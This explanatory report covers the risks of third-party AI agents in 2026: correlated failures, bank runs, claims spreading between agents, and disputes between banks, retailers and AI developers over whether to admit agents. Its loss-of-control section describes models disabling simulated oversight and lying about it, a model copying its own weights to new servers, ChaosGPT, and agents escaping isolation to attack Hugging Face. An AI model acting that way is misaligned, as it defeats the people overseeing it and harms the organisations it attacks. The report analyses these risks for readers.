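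An office agent could cause an accident at a plant that followed this advice only if it got into the control network, changed a dangerous setting unnoticed, and defeated the plant's separate safety systems. The first step is becoming easier in some places, because manufacturers now sell industrial devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. OpenAI's agents also got out of a supposedly isolated system in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face. That incident is weak evidence about the last step, because stolen passwords can't disable a mechanical relief valve. CISA's guidance is a list of precautions, and its worked example, in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional.

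### When every copy makes the same mistake

Agents can also cause trouble because there are many of them. Suppose 10,000 homes have agents that are allowed to call the fire department when a smoke detector goes off. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of calling by mistake on any given day, the department will get an average of ten false calls a day. That average alone isn't enough to tell whether the department can cope.

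| How the mistakes are related | Average false calls per day | A bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent errs independently | 10 | About 21 calls, roughly once in 1,000 days |
| All agents run on one model and err together | 10 | 10,000 calls, once in 1,000 days |
| Half the agents run on a second model, whose errors are unrelated to the first's | 10 | 5,000 calls, twice in 1,000 days |

Real agents would fall between the first two rows. If N agents each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. With 10,000 agents, even a correlation as small as ρ = 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 32 calls a day, ten times what it would be if the agents were independent.

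Failures among copies of a model are probably somewhat correlated. The copies have the same gaps in their training, a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day, and a hidden instruction that fools one will probably fool many others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, adds that agents may fail together if they use the same tools. But the copies won't all behave identically, because developers usually build some randomness into a model's output and users give their agents different instructions.

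A developer who tests agents one at a time would measure the same 0.1% error rate in every row of the table. To find the difference between the rows, they would have to run many copies at once and expose them all to the same disturbance, such as a power cut that makes every detector report a fault.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that there was limited evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems. The Hugging Face attack in July fits the prediction of correlated failures, since nearly all the attackers ran on one model. But the attackers were also encouraging each other, so we can't tell how much of their behavior came from the shared model.

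### Crowded offices and bank runs

Agents could overwhelm a public office even if they all worked perfectly and every user acted reasonably. Suppose a city's housing office has the staff to read 300 applications a week. People looking for a home apply only for the few apartments they want most, because each form takes an evening. If 2,000 of them use agents that each apply for ten apartments, the office receives 20,000 applications, and someone without an agent may wait months for a reply.

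This forecast assumes that many people use agents for the same task and that the office takes no countermeasures, such as allowing only one application per person at a time. The closest examples so far are small: the overloaded mail server in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, and the internal service that OpenAI's agents crashed. Emergency lines have fewer defenses than a housing office because they can't easily make callers wait or prove who they are. The OpenClaw agent that phoned a restaurant could presumably have dialed an emergency number just as easily.

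Agents could turn a false report about a bank into a real bank run. For example, a bank might hold $10 billion in deposits and be able to pay out $1 billion in a day. If a false report of trouble at the bank appeared, agents told to keep customers' savings safe would all read it the same way if they ran on the same model. Those that controlled 15% of the deposits would try to withdraw $1.5 billion within minutes. The bank couldn't pay, which would seem to confirm the report, and the remaining customers would rush to withdraw too. Agents that trade shares could start a similar spiral, as each sale lowers the price and prompts the next one.

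Bank runs can happen without agents. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within two days in March 2023 after its customers rushed to withdraw their money. Agents would mainly leave less time to correct a false report. The least certain part of this scenario is whether customers will let agents move large sums without asking them first. If agents have to wait for approval, withdrawals will spread out over hours or days, because some users will be asleep and others will check the news. Banks could also delay large transfers, as many exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall in prices.

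### Mistakes that spread

Agents increasingly receive information from other agents. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a literature review in which a lead agent divides the reading among several others and combines their results. If one of those agents invents a finding, the lead agent may base its conclusion on it, and readers of the review see only the finished text.

A false claim could spread like an infection between agents that belong to different people. Suppose each agent that believes the claim sends it to 20 others, and each recipient has a 4% chance of believing it and passing it on. Each agent then convinces 0.8 others on average, and the claim dies out after an average of about five agents have believed it. If the chance rises to 6%, each agent convinces 1.2 others on average, and the claim can keep spreading. Slightly more careful checking by agents could therefore make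 a large difference. But if the agents share a model, a 4% average can hide a serious problem, because most claims may convince almost none of them while an occasional one convinces nearly all.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixing individual agents can't prevent such failures, because the danger comes from how the agents interact. That seems too strong for the infection example, where a more skeptical model would help a great deal. Their argument is more convincing for the housing office, where no agent has a fault to fix.

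Research systems provide some evidence, since agents influenced each other in both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's tests. But those agents shared a workplace or at least a task. Agents in separate households have fewer reasons to read each other's messages, although those that handle email will receive more and more mail written by other agents.

### Losing control altogether

The most serious forecast is that people will permanently lose control of AI systems. The argument goes back to early computer scientists such as Alan Turing. A system might have a goal that conflicts with what people want. Shutting it down would keep it from achieving that goal, so it would have a reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself to other computers, or stop people from interfering. If it did this well enough, people might not be able to regain control.

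ChaosGPT was an early and unserious attempt to make an AI agent cause catastrophic harm. In April 2023, an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity and let it run without asking for approval. It searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused, and posted about its plans on Twitter. It had neither the ability nor the access it needed to destroy humanity.

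Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. They define loss of control strictly, as when no one controls the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others consider such outcomes implausible.

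In February, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this type. Models had shown some of the necessary abilities in laboratory tests. When researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied files presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents tended to lose track of long tasks.

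The last point now looks dated, since many of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack worked for days. In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, concluded that all three conditions had come together in that incident. However, the panel says its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel also defines loss of control more broadly, to include any situation where humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

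The incident arguably meets the panel's definition, because for several days nobody at OpenAI was directing or constraining the agents. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI shut down the internal model behind most of the attack once it knew what was happening. Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. The forecast depends heavily on an agent continuing to operate after its developer has discovered it and tried to shut it down, which nobody has yet seen in the real world.

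### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues divide AI systems into five levels and argue against building fully autonomous agents. All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
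| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of two or more paths to take | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what input | Which actions are possible |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it writes and runs new code | Nothing, if no limits are set |

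Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a way around any such limit. The researchers see no clear benefit in building such agents and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realized the alarm was false.

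Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by sorting research and product claims under 14 values, such as privacy and safety, and judging how each changes as autonomy increases. They did not measure accident rates, so their claim that risk rises at every level rests on argument, though it is plausible. Their claim that the last level has no clear benefit is less convincing, because coding agents write and run new code, which is what programmers want from them. They could answer that they object only to agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a well-built sandbox would then be acceptable, while OpenClaw running on someone's computer without a sandbox would come close to what they oppose.

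In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can contain even very capable AI with familiar methods. In their view, a system is dangerous because of its power to change the world, and people can withhold that power however capable the system becomes. They would give an agent only the access its job requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and use circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

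Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's goals lead to disaster, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. But they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and their remedy is to prevent any one company from becoming so dominant.

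The events of 2026 give each side some support. The UN panel's immediate lesson from the Hugging Face attack was that OpenAI had neglected basic security, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the panel's more serious worry is that training can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide it, and it doubts that today's safeguards will work against agents that understand them. OpenAI also kept testing for weeks after its staff had seen forbidden behavior, unlike the immediate shutdown in the paperclip example. Even Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, says that the transition won't be smooth by default and that hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. That essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, but an agent that attacked a hospital on its own would exploit the same weaknesses.

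Both sides want people to keep control and to limit what agents can reach, so they agree more than their titles suggest. They differ over whether those limits will hold once an agent can write its own code, which depends largely on where the limits are enforced. If the user with the $84 electricity bill sets a spending cap in a file on her own laptop, an agent with access to the command line might be able to change it. If her bank caps payments by agents at $100 a day, the agent would have to break into the bank to spend more, whatever code it wrote.

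## Why websites, banks and apps refuse third-party agents

In October 2026, several of the largest American banks and brokers refused to let agents make any payments, even under a cap such as $100 a day. Amazon had blocked Muse a month earlier, and other websites also restrict agents. The companies mostly cite safety, but many could also lose money if agents come between them and their customers.

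### The banks' moves in October 2026

JPMorgan Chase went first. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that admitting just any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The bank confirmed the same day that it was already blocking them. The details below come mainly from National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a legal update written for banks, and the rest from IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

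| Institution | What it blocks | What an agent can still do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Third parties that log in with a customer's credentials | Read balances and some other data through approved connectors | Chief executive and spokeswoman |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorized agents that log in for clients | Read balances and do research, once Schwab has built the connections | Chief executive |
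| Citi | Agents that log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Read limited data through certain providers | Company statement |
| Bank of America | Agents that move money | Read balances through authorized connectors | Press reports. Its chief executive wants a person involved when money leaves an account |
| Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms | Not specified | Unnamed sources |
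| Wells Fargo | Nothing outright, but it may cut off any agent | Whatever the login allows, at the customer's own risk | Terms that take effect on 24 November |

Read-only access usually goes through a company such as Plaid, which links financial apps to bank accounts. With this access, an agent could tell a user that her $84 electricity bill is due and that she has enough money to cover it, but she would have to pay it herself. JPMorgan has set no date for letting agents do more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

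### What the banks say they have seen

*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 22 October, cites unnamed people who say that banks have found agents operating inside customers' accounts. Customers had given most of these agents their passwords. Some agents had phoned call centers or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

The banks' on-the-record statements are much milder. A Chase spokesperson told Axios that customers should not give their passwords to anyone, and Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Two people told Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but only Axios reported the claim that agents had exceeded their instructions. Gulf News points out that neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money.

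The same article also gives a reason to doubt the claim about independent action. Mills's sources say that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's actions. A bank sees the clicks but not the conversation that led to them. If an agent moves $24 from savings to checking, the bank can't know whether the customer forbade it, allowed it or asked for it. Some of the "rogue" agents may therefore have been following instructions.

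Schwab gives the only public numbers. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told Bloomberg that the firm blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. He takes this as a sign that people aren't ready to trust AI with their accounts. He may be right, but the count excludes any agents Schwab fails to detect.

### Customer, agent or thief?

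Operators say they struggle to tell agents from people, and they have good evidence. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser looked to websites like a person using Chrome. One bank executive told Axios that a bank may also be unable to tell an authorized agent from one that got in without permission. However, a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot agents using customers' passwords. Both accounts could be true, but of different agents, or the Reuters source may not know how many agents go undetected.

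Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) describes two companies whose defenses have blocked agents they meant to let in. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners and wants Muse to shop on its site, but its checks for human visitors have stopped Muse anyway. This is some of the most convincing evidence because Walmart has nothing to gain from the problem. Zillow, a property website, admits that its defenses against data harvesting sometimes catch agents it permits.

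The growing popularity of agents also makes fraud harder to find. Suppose a bank's security software flags every login that looks automated. If thieves' programs make ten such logins a day and no customers use agents, the bank can block all ten without inconveniencing any customers. If 1,000 customers then start using agents that each log in once a day, the software flags 1,010 logins a day. To block the thieves, the bank would have to block the customers' agents too.

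Agents could help by identifying themselves, and operators are entitled to be annoyed when they don't. But a thief's program can also claim to be Muse, so this only helps if the bank can verify the claim. This is therefore a reason to refuse agents that hide or can't prove who they are, but not agents that can prove it.

### One login carries every power

Banks also object to the unlimited access that comes with a customer's password. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, calls sharing credentials "not secure". According to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*, his bank opposed the practice long before Muse existed, because budgeting apps used to log in with customers' passwords and copy the figures off the screen.

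This is probably the banks' best argument, but it only applies to agents that log in with the customer's password. Theo Wasserberg of Embat, a financial technology company, says businesses have long let other people act on their accounts through mandates, which set limits, require a second approval and record who authorized what. He wants a digital version for agents, according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). A customer could then let her agent pay her electricity supplier, and nobody else, up to $100 a month. A planted instruction or a mistake could cost her at most $100 a month, and the money would still go to the supplier.

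Banks would need time to build such mandates for ordinary customers and make them secure. Schwab's planned connections show that it can restrict agents to particular actions, though it has chosen not to let them move money. A bank has a strong case for refusing agents that log in with customers' passwords while it builds something better, but that case will weaken if it never provides the mandates.

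### Who pays for a wrong transfer?

Wurster objects to Muse because neither Schwab nor the client can control it, so it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong. If an agent mistakenly sends $8,400 instead of $84 to the electricity supplier, the customer will probably ask her bank for the money first. The agent's maker may be a volunteer project with no money and no customer service.

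Banks have started to shift liability for agents' actions to customers. Under JPMorgan's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does. Wells Fargo's terms are similar. Dimon calls this a "liability transfer" that customers should understand (quoted in Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). Amazon's terms similarly make customers accept responsibility for all activity under their account (ConductAtlas, *Amazon Conditions of Use*).

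If these terms hold up in court, banks have less reason to block agents for fear of paying for their mistakes. Wells Fargo has accepted this reasoning and lets customers use agents at their own risk, while JPMorgan both blocks agents and shifts liability to customers. JPMorgan could reply that the terms may not hold up in every lawsuit, that its staff must investigate each dispute regardless of who pays, and that customers who lose their savings will blame the bank whatever they agreed to.

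Agent makers could also share the cost. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS. Cybernews reports that Meta already covers problems with Muse's purchases, including loss and damage, up to $1,000 per claim. That would cover most shopping, but not a large transfer.

### Ten errors a day

Users and operators can agree on how often agents make mistakes and still disagree about whether to allow agents. Suppose one agent session in 100,000 ends in a harmful error. A user who sends her agent to the bank twice a week has about a 0.1% chance of suffering one in a year. If the bank handles a million such sessions a day, it gets ten harmful errors a day, or 3,650 a year. She can reasonably ignore the risk, but the bank needs staff to handle the errors.

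The large number of errors doesn't by itself justify a ban, because the benefits also grow with the number of sessions. If each error costs the bank $500 to investigate and refund, the cost is half a cent per session. Most users would happily pay that to avoid five minutes on a bank's website. But the bank bears the cost, even though the user is the one who saves time. A small fee or an insurance policy could fix this mismatch.

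A fee is harder to set when the error rate varies from agent to agent and the bank can't tell which agent it is dealing with. Errors may also arrive together, and a year's worth that would be a nuisance at ten a day would be a crisis if all 3,650 came in one morning. Banks also have to compare agents with customers, who send money to the wrong person too. If customers made the same mistakes at the same rate, agents wouldn't add to the bank's losses.

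### Harm to other customers

A user can accept an agent's risks for herself but not for strangers. According to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026), The Verge found in October 2026 that someone could use Muse to keep items off the market on The RealReal, a website for secondhand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a cart. A person could do this by hand but would soon tire of it. The RealReal updated its defenses against bots. It could also have limited how often anyone can reserve the same item, which would have stopped the hoarding without affecting agents that shop normally.

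Agents that phone a bank could likewise keep other callers waiting, but Mills's sources don't say how many calls there have been.

Operators also cite privacy. Signal's block protects the other people in a conversation, who never agreed to an agent reading it. Amazon objects that Muse can see order histories and account pages, and describes it as an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts", according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Amazon's privacy complaint is weaker than Signal's because most of that information belongs to the customer who sent Muse there, although the pages may include the addresses of friends who have received gifts.

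### Amazon's agent policy and its block of Muse

On 4 March 2026 Amazon introduced an Agent Policy for the businesses that sell through its website. Agents must identify themselves as automated, follow the policy and stop using Amazon's services if Amazon asks, according to its *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* (2026). In reply to the announcement, one seller asked whether the rules cover ordinary software that fetches new orders and sends back tracking numbers. Another accused Amazon of copying information from other websites while forbidding sellers to copy information from Amazon's.

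Amazon's terms for shoppers are more specific. An agent must include its name in every request to the website. It must not imitate a person's typing or complete CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out machines, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* reproduces these rules, which would help Amazon tell agents from people and from thieves. But the terms also ban any agent that Amazon has told to stay away, even if it follows every other rule.

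Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the app. Shoppers who sent Muse to the website saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the terms they had agreed to. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon objects that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalized recommendations.

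Meta's assurance that Muse can't see the passwords it uses is compatible with Amazon's point about credentials. A password hidden from the model can still be stored on Meta's servers, where a break-in might expose it.

Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely, which goes further than asking for Muse to identify itself. Amazon's spokesperson argued that apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon is claiming a right to refuse agents, and that right would apply equally to a perfectly safe one.

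Meta could answer that Muse is more like a friend the customer sends to pick up her dinner. That comparison isn't perfect either, since a friend doesn't visit for millions of people. But it explains why a customer might feel that Amazon is interfering more with her choice of helper than with Meta's business.

### Adverts and deposits

Amazon's advertising business earned $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 22% in a year, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026). Much of its value depends on shoppers seeing sponsored products while they look for something else. An agent told to find the cheapest phone charger has no reason to consider them. Perplexity, which Amazon is suing over its Comet browser, argues that protecting this revenue is Amazon's real reason for keeping agents out. Amazon argues in its complaint that agent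 traffic imposes costs on its advertising systems, which have to filter out visitors who aren't human.

Amazon's current losses are probably small, because few people shop through agents yet, as TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* notes. Future losses are a bigger concern. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, brought in $12 billion of extra sales in 2025 by the company's count. If customers get used to asking Muse instead, Meta will decide which shops they see first.

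Banks similarly worry about losing deposits. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns $10 a year and could earn $400 at 4%. An agent could move the money to a higher-paying account whenever it wasn't needed for bills, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds for its loans. National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year, and lists the loss of deposits first among the banks' concerns.

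Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, calls the fear "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly, Pan reports. Scharf has a reason to reassure investors, since bank shares had come under pressure after Muse topped the download charts. His argument also overlooks that so much money stays at 0.1% because people don't get around to moving it, which an agent would do for them.

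JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves her money to earn more interest. The bank evidently thinks software can do this safely, at least when the bank runs it. JPMorgan has more control over its own tool than over a third-party agent, because it can test the tool, limit what it does and correct its mistakes. But the only automatic tool the customer can use comes from the bank, which profits when she leaves her money where it is.

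### Agents that pay or sign

Several operators admit some outside agents and refuse others. Yelp admits outside agents only if their makers pay for a data license, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*. Delta has no arrangement for third-party agents to book flights on its website, but has not confirmed that it deliberately blocks any.

eBay's rules from late 2025 ban "buy-for-me agents" and other bots that place orders without human review. They also kept automated agents out of shopping carts, with an exception for Google's shopping bot, according to Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025). The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas predicted there that every retailer would come to welcome AI companies that had signed a partnership and refuse the rest.

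In November 2026 eBay's restrictions went beyond purchases. The Paypers reports that a user who had asked Muse for a daily digest of watches for sale found that it could no longer read the listings. The dangers of payments don't explain the block, since he hadn't asked Muse to buy anything. eBay said that it permits AI search and some browsing but blocks unauthorized data harvesting, for instance to train models. It did not explain why Muse had lost access, and by 12 November the block seemed to come and go.

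A similar dispute began in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of a phone agent that could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Users soon reported trouble with Tencent's WeChat and with Alibaba's shopping and payment apps. ByteDance then switched off the agent's control of WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps. Tencent said existing security checks caused the trouble. This is plausible, since Walmart's checks stop an agent that Walmart wants. But Tencent and Alibaba both have AI assistants that compete with ByteDance's, and outsiders can't see what triggered a check.

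A service that charges for access may still restrict agents for safety reasons. A signed contract gives it a name, a contact and someone to sue, which can make the other company's agent safer to admit. JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid ended in a paid agreement for access to data. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* reports that only 13% of the data requests reaching the bank had come from customers making transactions. The rest still used the bank's computers, so a charge could reflect real costs. To judge these deals, we would need to know whether they require any security testing or only a fee.

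### Telling protection from self-interest

Most operators probably have both motives, and the two often recommend the same thing. They make different predictions in a few places.

| What to look at | If the aim is to protect customers | If the aim is to protect revenue | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions the operator blocks | Payments and account changes | Browsing and comparing prices as well | Banks allow reading. Amazon blocks browsing too |
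| Which agents get in | Any that meet a published safety standard | Those whose makers pay or sign a deal | Yelp charges. Amazon publishes rules but can refuse an agent that follows them |
| The operator's own agent | It faces the same limits | It can do what rivals can't | JPMorgan is testing a tool that moves money. Amazon says its agent that buys from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out |
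| Harm per session | Higher with agents than without | No clear difference | No public comparison seems to exist |

On this evidence, the banks' refusal to accept shared passwords seems meant to protect customers, since they let agents read data through a safer route. Their refusal to offer any safe way to pay is harder to judge this early. Amazon's block on browsing seems to have more to do with control over its customers, and so does a default setting at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Engadget reports that since 15 September, websites that join Cloudflare have blocked agents by default on pages that carry adverts. If the setting were designed to protect customers, it would have started with the pages where they log in or pay.

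The operators could settle much of the argument by publishing how often agent sessions lead to fraud, disputes or mistaken payments, compared with sessions in which customers do the same tasks themselves. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan can also be compared, because Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's risk and JPMorgan blocks them. If disputes rise at Wells Fargo during 2027 but not at JPMorgan, the case for blocking will be stronger. The comparison would be rough, because people who want to use an agent may move to Wells Fargo, and those who do may be more or less careful than most customers.

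## Why AI developers restrict third-party agent software

An AI developer has power over an agent because the developer supplies its model, whereas a bank can refuse an agent because the agent acts on the bank's system. In 2026 Anthropic and Google restricted people who ran OpenClaw on paid subscriptions. This was mostly a dispute about price, though many reports described it as a ban on OpenClaw.

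OpenClaw users can pay for Anthropic's Claude per request, with an API key, or through a subscription with a flat monthly fee. Anthropic set that fee with its own apps in mind, such as Claude Code. Early in 2026, many people connected OpenClaw to their subscriptions, so someone paying $20 a month could run an agent day and night in software Anthropic hadn't made.

### Anthropic's change of 4 April

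In February Anthropic changed Claude Code's documentation to say that using a subscription's login "in any other product, tool, or service" broke its terms. After an outcry, it said nothing was changing, according to *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* (Engineer's Codex). But from 4 April, subscribers' usual limits would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw", according to an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026).

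Anthropic never fully cut OpenClaw off from Claude, as VentureBeat (2026) explains in an article that nonetheless calls the restriction a "blanket ban". Subscribers could still run Claude in OpenClaw with an API key, or by paying for "extra usage" on top of their subscription, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. Anthropic also gave them a one-time credit worth a month's fee, which Anthropic (2026) said they could spend in third-party products. For some hobbyists, though, the new price may have amounted to a ban. The Next Web (2026) reported cost increases of up to 50 times, enough to turn a $20 bill into $1,000.

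Anthropic then changed its policy several times. The details below come from Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), VentureBeat, ClawdBytes (2026), 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) and *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What changed for subscribers who use OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| 4 April | Their subscription stops covering it. API keys and extra usage still work |
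| By 21 April | OpenClaw says Anthropic's staff have allowed use through Claude Code's command-line program again |
| May | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for such use, charged at API prices |
| 15 June | Anthropic suspends the credit two hours after announcing its start. Third-party use counts against ordinary subscription limits |
| 7 October | The Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions gain monthly credits for use with an API key |
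| 12 November | A new policy forbids reselling subscriptions through third-party services |

Anthropic's rules in November 2026 restrict third-party agents without banning them completely. Anthropic reserves subscription logins for ordinary use of its own apps, and forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login or sending requests through a customer's subscription. But a customer may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw's set-up guide, *Anthropic*, explains how OpenClaw can work through that copy without reading or storing the login.

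This permission may not last. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid automated access without an API key unless the company explicitly allows it, and its note of 15 June says only that third-party use draws on the subscription "for now". Other harnesses may get different treatment. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from July, reports that every request through a harness called Pi still cost extra when the blogger logged in with a Claude subscription. This may be because Pi used the login directly, while OpenClaw goes through Claude Code.

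### Google suspends users and OpenAI welcomes them

Google acted earlier and more harshly. In February it suspended OpenClaw users who had reached its Gemini models through Antigravity, its AI platform for programmers. They had signed in to OpenClaw with their Google accounts, which gave them Gemini at a subsidized price. Some also reported temporary trouble with Gmail, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026). These suspensions were closer to a ban than Anthropic's change was, because subscribers lost access to a Google product they had paid for.

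Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" that had slowed the service for everyone else. But he admitted that some users had not known they were breaking the terms, Business Today (2026) reports. In *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage*, one suspended subscriber had assumed that Google approved because OpenClaw offered a "Sign in with Google" option. "Malicious" seems the wrong word for such people. Mohan also mentioned "limited capacity", which suggests Google's problem was much like Anthropic's. Google later began restoring the accounts.

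OpenAI has taken the opposite approach. It hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February, and OpenClaw lets people run its agents on a ChatGPT subscription, on the principle that "you should not have to pay twice for the same model". Zed, which makes a code editor, also thanks OpenAI for supporting subscriptions in third-party tools. OpenAI has a commercial reason to allow this, since Anthropic's restrictions annoyed the programmers OpenAI wants as customers. VentureBeat quotes one who had become "increasingly bullish about OpenAI" after the announcement in May.

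### A $20 subscription and an agent that never sleeps

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, explained the April change by saying subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (quoted by Axios).

Developers measure text in tokens, which here means short pieces of text. According to OpenClaw's guide, Anthropic charges API customers $4 for every million tokens its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 for every million it writes. Storing recently processed text in Anthropic's cache costs $5 per million tokens, and rereading it from the cache costs $0.20 per million.

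Suppose a subscriber asks Claude 20 questions a day, and for each one the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500. Another subscriber's agent sends a request every two minutes, day and night, to check for new mail and work through her errands. Each time, the model reads 50,000 tokens of instructions, history and tool results and writes 500. Of those 50,000 tokens, 48,000 are the same as in the previous request.

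| Use in a 30-day month | Requests | Price per request | Value at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person asking questions | 600 | $0.03 | $18 |
| Agent that uses the cache | 21,600 | $0.03 | $639 |
| Agent that doesn't use the cache | 21,600 | $0.21 | $4,536 |

The price is $20 for a person, for an agent that runs all day, and for an all-day agent whose harness doesn't use the cache. The first agent costs about 35 times as much to serve as the person, and the second costs seven times as much as the first. VentureBeat reports that Cherny gave poor use of the cache as one reason third-party tools were hard to sustain.

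The real losses would be smaller than the table's figures. API prices presumably include some profit, and Anthropic limits usage in each five-hour session, so the most wasteful agent would often have to stop. Still, VentureBeat says that some subscribers used hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of tokens beyond what they paid. Anthropic was also short of computing power at the time, and heavy users could leave less for others.

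Cost is a good reason to charge heavy users more, but not to base the price on who made the harness. Someone can run Claude Code from a script all night, while an OpenClaw user who asks three questions a day costs Anthropic very little. The credit Anthropic announced in May fitted the cost argument better, because it would have covered automated use of Anthropic's own command-line program as well as OpenClaw.

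### An advantage for the developer's own agents

The April rule gave people a reason to choose Claude Code or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, over OpenClaw. Cherny said Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". The Next Web reported that Steinberger, who by then worked for a competitor, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. VentureBeat pointed out that Google's suspensions cut off a tool close to OpenAI from Google's best models.

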